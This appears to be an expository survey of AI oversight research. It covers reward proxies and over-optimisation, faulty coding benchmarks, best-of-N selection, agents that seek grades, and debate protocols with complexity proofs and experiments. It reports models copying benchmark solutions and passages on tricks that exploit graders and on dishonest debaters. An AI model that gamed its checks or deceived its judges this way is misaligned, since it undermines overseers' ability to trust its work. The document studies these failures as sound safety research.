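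This proxy measures whether raters would like an answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one model's answer gives Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, while another's gives Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the data do not show whether this was because it was correct or because it was longer and sounded more careful. If raters often cannot tell which answer is correct, the reward model will learn to score the qualities that raters can see.

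A rubric splits the judgement into written criteria, and a language model checks an answer against each one. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives one point for each of five ordinary qualities, such as plain language, and two points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction. An answer without the warning can score 5 points, while an answer with the warning and two of the qualities scores only 4. The developer can fix this by giving no points to answers that omit the warning. Verma similarly recommends making rewards with several components depend on the answer being correct. But a rubric cannot cover a fault its author did not think of, and the model that applies it can make mistakes.

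### Checks that can only reject

Many proxies are better at finding bad answers than at confirming good ones. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study one-sided checks, which are reliable when they reject an answer but not when they accept one. They measured several such checks on answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any further training.

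| Tasks | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (coding) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (coding) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
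| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own answer | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The public tests for TACO and CodeContests catch similar shares of wrong answers, but an accepted answer is three times as likely to be wrong on TACO because TACO is harder for the model. On CodeContests, about 25 of every 100 attempts are correct. The tests miss 8.7% of the 75 wrong ones, so about 6.5 of the 31.5 accepted answers are wrong. On TACO, the figures imply that only about 6 attempts in 100 are correct, and the tests accept about 11 wrong ones. Even if a check catches the same share of wrong answers, the answers it accepts are therefore less likely to be correct as tasks get harder for the system, which is also when a supervisor most needs the check.

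Xu and colleagues compare two ways of training on such checks. In GRPO, a standard method, the model answers each question 16 times. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If the check accepts 4 of the 16 answers, each accepted answer scores +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Any wrong answers among the four get the same boost as the right ones.

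Their own method, negative-only policy optimisation, never rewards an accepted answer. It only makes rejected answers less likely, using this loss for each:

(2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

Here Δ is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The pressure on an answer weakens as training makes the answer less likely. With β = 1, it falls to a fifth of its initial strength when the answer is nine times less likely than at the start. The method also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the check accepted. With 4 acceptances out of 16, the pressure is a quarter of its full strength. With none, the model does not change, because rejections alone do not show what it should do instead.

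The results on CodeContests show the percentage of problems for which at least one of the model's attempts was correct.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Negative-only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With 16 attempts, the negative-only method averaged 52.9% across the five sets of tasks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% for the original model. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning from rejections expands what the model can do. But picking the correct answer out of the 16 or 512 requires the complete check, which nobody has in this setting. A user who takes the first answer does much better with GRPO. It raised the model's true accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, even though about a fifth of the answers that the tests accepted at the start were wrong.

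However, the improvement from GRPO did not carry over when Xu and colleagues tested the CodeContests-trained models on three other sets of coding problems with 16 attempts. The average score was 23.7% for the original model, 23.3% after GRPO, and 29.5% after negative-only training.

### Tests that fail correct work

Xu and colleagues count every failed test as proof of an error, reasoning that a correct program must pass. But a correct program can fail if a test checks for something the task doesn't require, and audits of two well-known coding benchmarks show that tests often do this.

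SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which found material faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one specific solution. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so these rates don't apply to the whole set. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty.

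One test file tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so a solution that worked perfectly but gave the function another name would fail with an error. In a second case, OpenAI found that the task described one bug in a mathematical function but the tests covered three, so models often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks in its public set, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If all of those faults made correct work fail, a model that solved every sound task would score about 70%. A much higher score would then be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the solutions or guessed details that the tasks did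 not mention.

Tests can also pass a model that hasn't solved the problem itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code worked, so it passed the tests, but the benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model could solve the problem. Only the record of the model's actions shows whether it did.

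These audits examined tests used to measure models, but developers also use tests of this kind as rewards. Training on them would reward a model for guessing the names the original programmer chose when the tests are too narrow, and for finding the answers when those are accessible.

### Choosing the best of N

A proxy can also select answers after training. The system writes N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how much this helps in a simple model. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its proxy score, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are jointly normal (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ. Then

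G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is a standard normal quantity independent of P. The system picks a candidate by looking only at P, so the chosen candidate's Z is still 0 on average. This gives

average G of the chosen candidate = ρ × average of the highest P among N candidates.

A perfect check has a ρ of 1, so a proxy with correlation ρ achieves ρ times the perfect check's gain for any N. With ten candidates, a perfect check improves quality by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 improves it by 0.77.

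Generating more candidates makes up for a weak proxy only slowly. For large N, the average highest score grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so a proxy whose correlation with true quality is ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect check with N. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 candidates to match ten. The exact figure is about 570, because the formula overestimates for small N, as Reddy M and Karmakar found in simulations.

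The model's predictions were poor outside simulations that met its assumptions. In a test with small computer programs, a proxy with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect check's result at 4,096 candidates. Language models acting as judges of code achieved 0.74 of the perfect result at 32 candidates, even though their correlation with the truth was only about 0.12. Selection depends on how a proxy ranks the candidates, especially near the top, and an ordinary correlation coefficient can miss this. When Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks instead, their predictions for the judges had a median error of about 4%.

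### Rare but large errors

In the normal model, more candidates always help. They may not when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose a proxy scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates exactly right, and the remaining one uses a trick that earns it a score of 10 whatever its quality. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.95.

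If none of the N candidates is a trick, the system picks the best one. Otherwise, it picks a trick, whose quality is average. The true gain is therefore 0.999^N times the gain of a perfect check.

| Candidates | Perfect check | Normal model with ρ = 0.95 | This proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.67 | 0.00 |

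A developer who tested this proxy on a few hundred random answers would probably see no errors, but using it to choose from 10,000 candidates would lead to a bad choice almost every time.

Training a system against a proxy is riskier than using the proxy to select among its answers, because training changes which answers the system produces. If one answer in a thousand contained a trick that exploited the proxy, and each round of training doubled the odds of a trick, just over half of the answers would contain one after ten rounds.

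Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy until the intended objective stops improving or gets worse. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 by optimising language models against a fixed reward model. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell.

Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced this pattern in a setting where a computer can calculate the true score exactly. Each of their 60 tasks had a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as doubling or squaring a number. The true score of a candidate program was the share of eight examples on which its output matched the hidden program's. The proxy was a simple statistical model whose only inputs were the operations in a program, which of them were next to each other, and the program's length.

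Picking one program at random gave an average true score of 0.079, while running 2,048 programs and picking the best gave 0.831. Picking by the proxy instead gave a true score that peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. Reddy M and Karmakar say that the pressure "actively *inverts*" the proxy, which is too strong, since 0.104 is still slightly better than picking at random. In a richer set of about ten billion programs, the true score levelled off and did not fall.

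They also trained a model with GRPO against a fixed reward model. Its proxy score rose while its true score, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. They present these small experiments as demonstrations of a mechanism. The experiments do not show how far a large model's performance would fall.

A system can be over-optimised without intending to deceive. When Reddy M and Karmakar told a language model to inflate a judge's score, the model failed. But selecting the answers that the judge overrated, from a set that nobody had written to fool it, produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the true score.

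### Agents that aim for the grade

A developer could also build an agent whose own aim is a high grade. One part, the actor, proposes plans, another part, the grader, scores them, and the actor cares about nothing except the score. Some alignment researchers argue that nobody should build an agent like this, for the following reasons:

1. Any grader that people can build for open-ended plans will badly overrate some of them.
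2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a wide search will come across overrated plans.
3. An actor that cares only about the score has no reason to avoid these plans, and it will prefer them if they score higher than any honest plan.
4. A more capable actor finds more of them. Improving the grader in response only makes two parts of one system work against each other.

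They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about her judging that he works hard. At first he would behave the same either way. But if he became far cleverer than she is, and what he cared about was her judgement, he would look for whatever makes her approve, including flaws in that judgement. A son who cared about working hard would have no reason to do this.

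The argument is about what the finished agent wants. It doesn't rule out using a grader in training, because a system trained with grades may come to care about the work itself.

Critics reply that this only moves the problem. The mother still has to instil a love of hard work, and her son might instead come to love difficulty, taking harder and harder courses while his marks get worse. Developers who want an AI to make diamonds might once mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the AI for it. The AI could then come to value pictures and pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds. On this view, the choice between the two designs depends on which error is larger in practice.

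The first group answers that slightly wrong values are less dangerous than a slightly wrong grader, because an agent would avoid plans that fool its own values rather than search for them. Like a person, it might also consider only two or three plans before acting. The critics doubt that this is much protection. Some process has to produce those plans, and if it selects strongly for the wrong thing, they will all be bad. People also consider few plans, and they still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies.

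Critics also point out that a grader does not have to be perfect as long as the actor cannot find its errors. The grader could refuse to score any plan it cannot evaluate safely. The reply is that the actor could also exploit errors in the rule for refusing.

The argument against grade-seeking agents is weakest where a sound check exists. Backward induction grades every tic-tac-toe move correctly, so an actor that can only choose moves has nothing to exploit. For goals with no sound check, there is a real danger that an agent will exploit its grader. But the proposed alternative, rewarding good behaviour carefully and explaining the reasons for it as a parent would, also relies on someone judging the behaviour. Both sides argue mainly from thought experiments, so it is hard to say how large either problem would be in a real system.

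### Keeping the proxy up to date

The best-supported remedy is to keep checking the proxy against the truth during training. In the GRPO experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar ran the code from 10% of the model's outputs and used the results to refit the reward model. The final true score was six times as high as with the fixed reward model. Refitting on a language-model judge's verdicts, with the same budget, worked less well.

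It also matters which outputs the developer checks, because an over-optimised proxy makes its most harmful errors on the outputs it rates highest. In the experiments with small programs, checking the outputs that the proxy currently rated highest was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones.

A stronger judge helps too. On two sets of short programming problems, a weak language-model judge became less accurate as the number of candidate solutions grew, while a stronger judge did significantly better. A second AI system can also help the judge by looking for flaws.

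Refitting requires correct labels for at least some outputs. These are easy to get for short programs, which a computer can run, but no supply of them exists for minimax moves in a chess middlegame or for the claim that a large program has no security holes.

### Optimising less

A developer can also limit how far training pushes the proxy. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward:

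average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the policy that training started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under π_ref times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward.

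For the proxy with one trick in 1,000 answers, a stronger penalty makes tricks rarer but can also limit the improvement in quality. With τ = 1, a trick's probability grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling, and tricks make up about 93% of the trained system's answers. With τ = 2, they make up about 12%, and average quality rises by about 0.44 standard deviations. With τ = 5, they make up less than 1%, but average quality rises by only 0.2 standard deviations.

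With the same proxy, picking the best of 100 candidates would raise quality by 2.27, so the method of limiting optimisation matters as much as the amount. The developer also has to know when to stop. In this example, the best number of candidates is between 100 and 200, but working that out requires knowing how common the tricks are. In the experiment with four-operation programs, the researchers could see the peak near 512 candidates only because they could run every program.

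### Learning from the tasks that can be checked

The last remedy is to train a system on goals that people can check and hope that its good behaviour carries over to goals they cannot check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way to study when this works. They replace the single proxy with a large collection of requirements, each with its own error measure, range of situations and limit on acceptable error. The developer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on others.

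Separate limits for each area prevent good performance in one from hiding failure in another. In one driving example, a model learns to predict what human drivers do. Suppose one situation in 10,000 involves a hazard, and the model gives only a 50% probability to steering around it. By the usual logarithmic measure, this adds 0.69 to the error in that situation but only 0.00007 to the average, so a tiny improvement on empty roads would outweigh it. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement, no improvement on empty roads can make up for failing it.

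They prove that testing on new requirements can show how well a system meets the whole population of requirements, though precise estimates take many requirements and examples. Their measure is the average squared amount by which the error exceeds its limit, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much this measure differs between the training requirements and the whole population. That estimate is still coarse, since a system that exceeded every limit by 0.3 would score only 0.09. A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer requirements. If a system passes 300 requirements drawn at random, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 1% of the population.

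Both guarantees cover only the population of requirements from which the tester draws. The test cannot include a requirement that nobody can check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to choose requirements that capture what people want, or when learning carries over to new requirements.

The experimental evidence is limited and mixed. The negative-only method improved results on new sets of coding problems and GRPO did not, but all of these problems had tests. The Chomp program that Kong and colleagues trained on a solver's moves did worse in positions reached by random moves than in its own games. Reddy M and Karmakar argue that recent gains from reinforcement learning are concentrated in mathematics, code and other areas with quick, reliable checks. If they are right, skill gained on checkable tasks has carried over only partly to tasks without such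 checks, but they do not measure this.

It is difficult to measure directly how a system behaves on tasks that nobody can check, because grading its work would require the missing check. Researchers can approximate the situation, as Xu and colleagues did, by training a system with a weak check and then grading it with a complete one that the training never used. This shows how the system behaves when its training check has gaps, but only on tasks for which somebody has a complete check.

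## Debate as a way to judge what the judge cannot check alone

If AlphaZero shows a novice a move in Go, the novice cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with a countermove, and once the two copies have finished the game, even a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues use this example to introduce debate, in which two AI systems try to refute each other before a judge weaker than both. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

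### The rules

A debate between two systems, Alice and Bob, goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

A training algorithm repeats this over many questions. Afterwards, users can stop at step 2 and read the answer.

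Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for each place would also cover things like the weather and the beaches, but the debaters follow a single line of argument. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues argue that a line chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree of arguments, just as one game between strong players is evidence about the opening move.

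### Why debate reaches PSPACE

When one system submits an answer with supporting evidence and a polynomial-time judge accepts or rejects it, the judge can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debate with polynomially many turns lets the same judge settle every question in PSPACE. Their proof uses the game in which two players set the variables of a formula. A method they describe for disputes about long simulations gives the same result more directly:

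1. Some machine answers the question using a polynomial amount of memory. A snapshot of the machine at any moment therefore has polynomial length, and the machine finishes within 2ᵖ steps, where p is a polynomial in the length of the question.
2. Alice argues that the answer is yes. She claims that the machine goes from its starting snapshot to a final snapshot showing "yes" in 2ᵖ steps.
3. Alice states the snapshot halfway through, which splits her claim into two claims about half as many steps.
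4. Bob chooses one half to dispute, and they repeat step 3 with that half.
5. After p rounds, the disputed claim covers a single step. The judge carries out this step, and Alice wins if the result matches her claim.

If the machine's answer is yes, Alice can give the true snapshot every time, and whichever step Bob ends up disputing will be correct. If the answer is no, her opening claim is false, so whatever halfway snapshot she gives, at least one half of the claim is false. If Bob chooses a false half in every round, Alice loses at the last step. The debater who is right can therefore always win, and a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰) takes only 100 rounds.

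The same halving works for counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She says that four lie between 0 and 7 and three between 8 and 15. Bob disputes the count for the upper range, which contains only two primes, 11 and 13. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 12 to 15. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15, and Bob disputes the count for 14 and 15. Alice must then name one of those two numbers as prime, and the judge can find a factor of either. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one for primality. Counting the primes of up to 100 digits this way would take about 330 rounds.

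Bob can choose correctly only if he knows the true counts. The theorem limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'.

### Questioning one system instead of two

Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs gives a judge the same reach with only one untrusted system to question. It extends a method for checking counts by Carsten Lund and colleagues. Suppose a system claims that all four settings of x and y make the formula "x or y" true, when only three do. The judge rewrites the formula as x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, and proceeds as follows:

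1. The judge asks for the total over y = 0 and y = 1, as an expression in x. The true expression is x + 1, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 over both values of x. To defend a total of 4, the system must send something else, such as 2x + 1.
2. The judge picks a random number for x from a large range, say 10. The false expression gives 21 and the true one gives 11. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the lie survives only if the judge happens to pick that point.
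3. The judge fixes y in the same way, computes x + y − xy for the chosen numbers, and finds that the system's value is wrong.

The random numbers replace Bob, and the judge does not have to know where the lie is. However, the judge needs the formula itself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails if the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement. A person can say whether a statement is true or false, but not what their verdict would be if its truth value were 10. Two competing systems can still convince a judge when the computation uses a black box. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the single-system proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* allow a black box if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of its answers, or if it has a special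 algebraic structure.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced a related idea, program checking, in 1989. A program checker tests a program's answer to one input by running the program on other inputs. The checker almost always accepts the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always rejects a wrong answer, however the program behaves on other inputs.

In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund published a proof that EXP-complete problems have polynomial-time checkers of this kind. Unbounded chess on an n by n board is EXP-complete, so a judge could test a program's claim that White can force a win by running the program on other positions. The theorem that no polynomial-time check works from the position and the move alone still holds, because this checker also uses the program's answers.

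The result places strict conditions on the program:

- Its reply to a question must not depend on earlier questions, because a program that remembered them could adapt its lies. A language model would meet this condition only if the operator cleared its context each time and removed any randomness.
- It must be right about the positions the checker asks about, which may be larger and more artificial than the original. A program that is right about the original position but wrong about these may fail.
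- It must answer at all. The checker counts each answer as one step, although a correct program for this game needs exponential time on some positions.

A strong chess engine would not pass, because it is not perfect on arbitrary positions on large boards.

### A ranking of training proposals

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) extends the analysis of debate to other ways of training AI systems with human supervision. He treats the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human can follow a strategy under which any optimal model gives correct answers.

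The class NEXP is like NP, but its certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The class R contains every question that some program can answer correctly in finite time.

| Class | Proposal | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning | The model copies the human |
| PSPACE | Debate | Two models argue before the human |
| EXP | Amplification | The human answers questions with the model's help, and the model learns to imitate the result |
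| EXP | Recursive reward modelling | Models trained earlier help the human score a new one |
| EXP | Market making | One model predicts the human's conclusion, and another looks for arguments that would change it |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | A debater can question separate copies of the opponent, which cannot coordinate their answers |
| R | Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages can refer to texts too long for the human to read |

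Hubinger first proved a lower bound of PSPACE for amplification and recursive reward modelling, then raised the bound for amplification to EXP in a follow-up. The higher bound also applies to recursive reward modelling, because his proof for that proposal reproduces amplification. All the entries in the table are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach a higher complexity class than the one listed.

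In Hubinger's proof for amplification, the human finds out how a long computation ends by carrying out one step, asking the model how the computation ends from there, and repeating the model's answer. An optimal model is right when one step remains, so it is also right when two remain, and so on back to the start. But the human checks only one step and trusts the model for the rest. Hubinger says that the human may be unable to verify the answer, and that the theorem guarantees only that an optimal model's answer is correct. He notes that debate would reach NP and not PSPACE if it were limited to questions whose answers the judge could verify.

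### Optimal play is itself a minimax goal

A debater's optimal statement, like a minimax move in chess, is the one that guarantees the best result against the strongest possible replies. A judge who cannot check whether a chess move meets this standard cannot check whether a statement does either. Debate therefore means that the judge, instead of verifying the answer, has to assume that the debaters argue optimally, which the judge also cannot verify.

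Without that assumption, a single verdict proves little. If Alice wins the halving debate, the judge has seen one correct step, but Bob may have disputed the wrong half. If she loses, she made a false claim somewhere, but she may have given a wrong snapshot while defending the right answer. Small error rates also compound over many rounds. If Alice is lying and Bob picks a false half 95% of the time, his chance of staying on a false claim is about 36% through 20 rounds and about 0.6% through 100.

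A commenter on Hubinger's post argues that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and P differs from PSPACE, then nobody can build the optimal players in these theorems, so safety arguments about them do not cover any real system. Another commenter replied that complexity classes are only an analogy here. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. They added that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, and that they trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges to the best policy given unlimited resources.

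The reply reasonably defends the theorems as a guide to design. If lying won under optimal play, better training would eventually produce better liars, so a designer should want rules under which honesty wins. But a theorem about optimal play does not show how close two trained systems come to playing optimally. Debate training is a form of self-play. Self-play left the Go program KataGo open to an attack that amateurs could copy, and it might similarly leave debaters with a shared blind spot.

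Irving and colleagues deal with part of the problem by letting a debater say that a question is too hard, if the debater can defend that answer. In a debate of 100 statements about who wins a board game, Alice could claim that the game will last too long for the debate to settle, and then try to delay the end for 100 moves. If Bob wins sooner, he refutes her, but the judge still depends on him to find the quick win.

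### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A debate can also fail when both debaters are strong and Bob knows that Alice is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up unplanned in earlier experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two 1,000-digit primes that neither debater knows, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on.

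Bob can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false. He would have to factor x to find out which. If he guesses, his chance of ending on a factor is about one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice does not know where the flaw is either, and did not need to know to build the argument. Even if people are good at recognising a flaw that someone points out, nobody can point out this one.

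In this example the judge could run the fast test too. For harder questions there may be no separate test, and then the judge could not tell Alice's argument from a correct one.

### Writing out every step

In their doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument as a computation of T steps, with the result of each one. Some steps call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks it. Alice cannot use claims that are too hard to check to hide the flaw, because Bob can go through all T steps himself.

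They prove that for a task that takes time T, an honest debater can always win in time proportional to T log T, which is only a little longer. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is, so in training on a long contract, a human rater would have to read only a few sentences per debate. This version of the theorem assumes that human judgement is deterministic. They also prove versions for judgements that vary by chance, under further assumptions.

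*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation made of a million logic gates. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and 3 more for the gate's output and its two inputs. If Alice claims that an "and" gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, she loses. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, since a single yes or no may take an expert hours.

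Doubly-efficient debate only works if someone writes out the complete argument, in steps that people could in principle judge one by one. For the 2,000-digit number, Alice would have to write out about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ divisions. For a chess middlegame, the full argument for a minimax move covers about 10⁶⁰ final positions. In both cases the protocol stops her from making the claim, which is safe but doesn't help the judge find the answer.

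### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, zooming form of debate but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice breaks her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims, and so for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn.
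4. After d levels, a human judges the last claim. At each level, Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and the gain grows with the size of the error.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick one that is true, where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice is rewarded only for errors that she can locate, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that she cannot find herself.

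Some correct arguments fail under these rules, because Bob can also give low probabilities to true subclaims that he cannot verify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is q.

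The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, honest play earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η.

An Alice who is right on 60% of questions can therefore get only about 60% of the reward that an honest and capable Alice is guaranteed. Developers could use her average reward to tell whether training had worked.

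Bob's reply takes more computation than Alice's strategy, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ/η², where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, 2³ᑫ alone is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own.

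### Sampling the evidence

Li and colleagues, three of whom found and fixed that error, have since proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

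Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but most of the 99 do not. Then at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not, and a paper picked at random from the 66 has more than a one in four chance of not supporting it. If she says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn her conclusion that most of the papers support her claim, and Bob can object.

In general, Bob stays on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, the complete argument has 970,299 final claims, but Bob catches a lie in a single debate with probability at least 1/64. Over about 190 debates, he would catch it with 95% probability. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy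 for either debater whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that learns about human judgements only by asking for them needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements, so no such protocol can do substantially better. Ordinary interactive proofs avoid this limit by using the description of the computation, but nobody has such a description of human judgement.

The limit matters for minimax goals because claims about perfect play are usually as sensitive as possible. If White claims a forced mate in ten, with 27 possible replies at each of nine turns, one good defence refutes the claim. Here ρ is 27, and the guarantee needs on the order of 27⁹ debates, or 7.6 trillion, one for every line in White's strategy. Bob may need far fewer if he is strong enough to find the defence, but no theorem guarantees that he will. Step-by-step proofs have the same weakness, since one false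 step invalidates them. These protocols save the most work on conclusions that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first small test in 2018. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a neural network, could not see. The honest debater named the correct digit and the liar named a wrong one, then they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. When the six pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. After a debate, the honest debater won for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. The debaters also could not lie about the pixels, which makes this much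 easier than debate in words.

Later experiments with language models had mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but it helped less consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles that a computer could grade. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended the solution with no critic.

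They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
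| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

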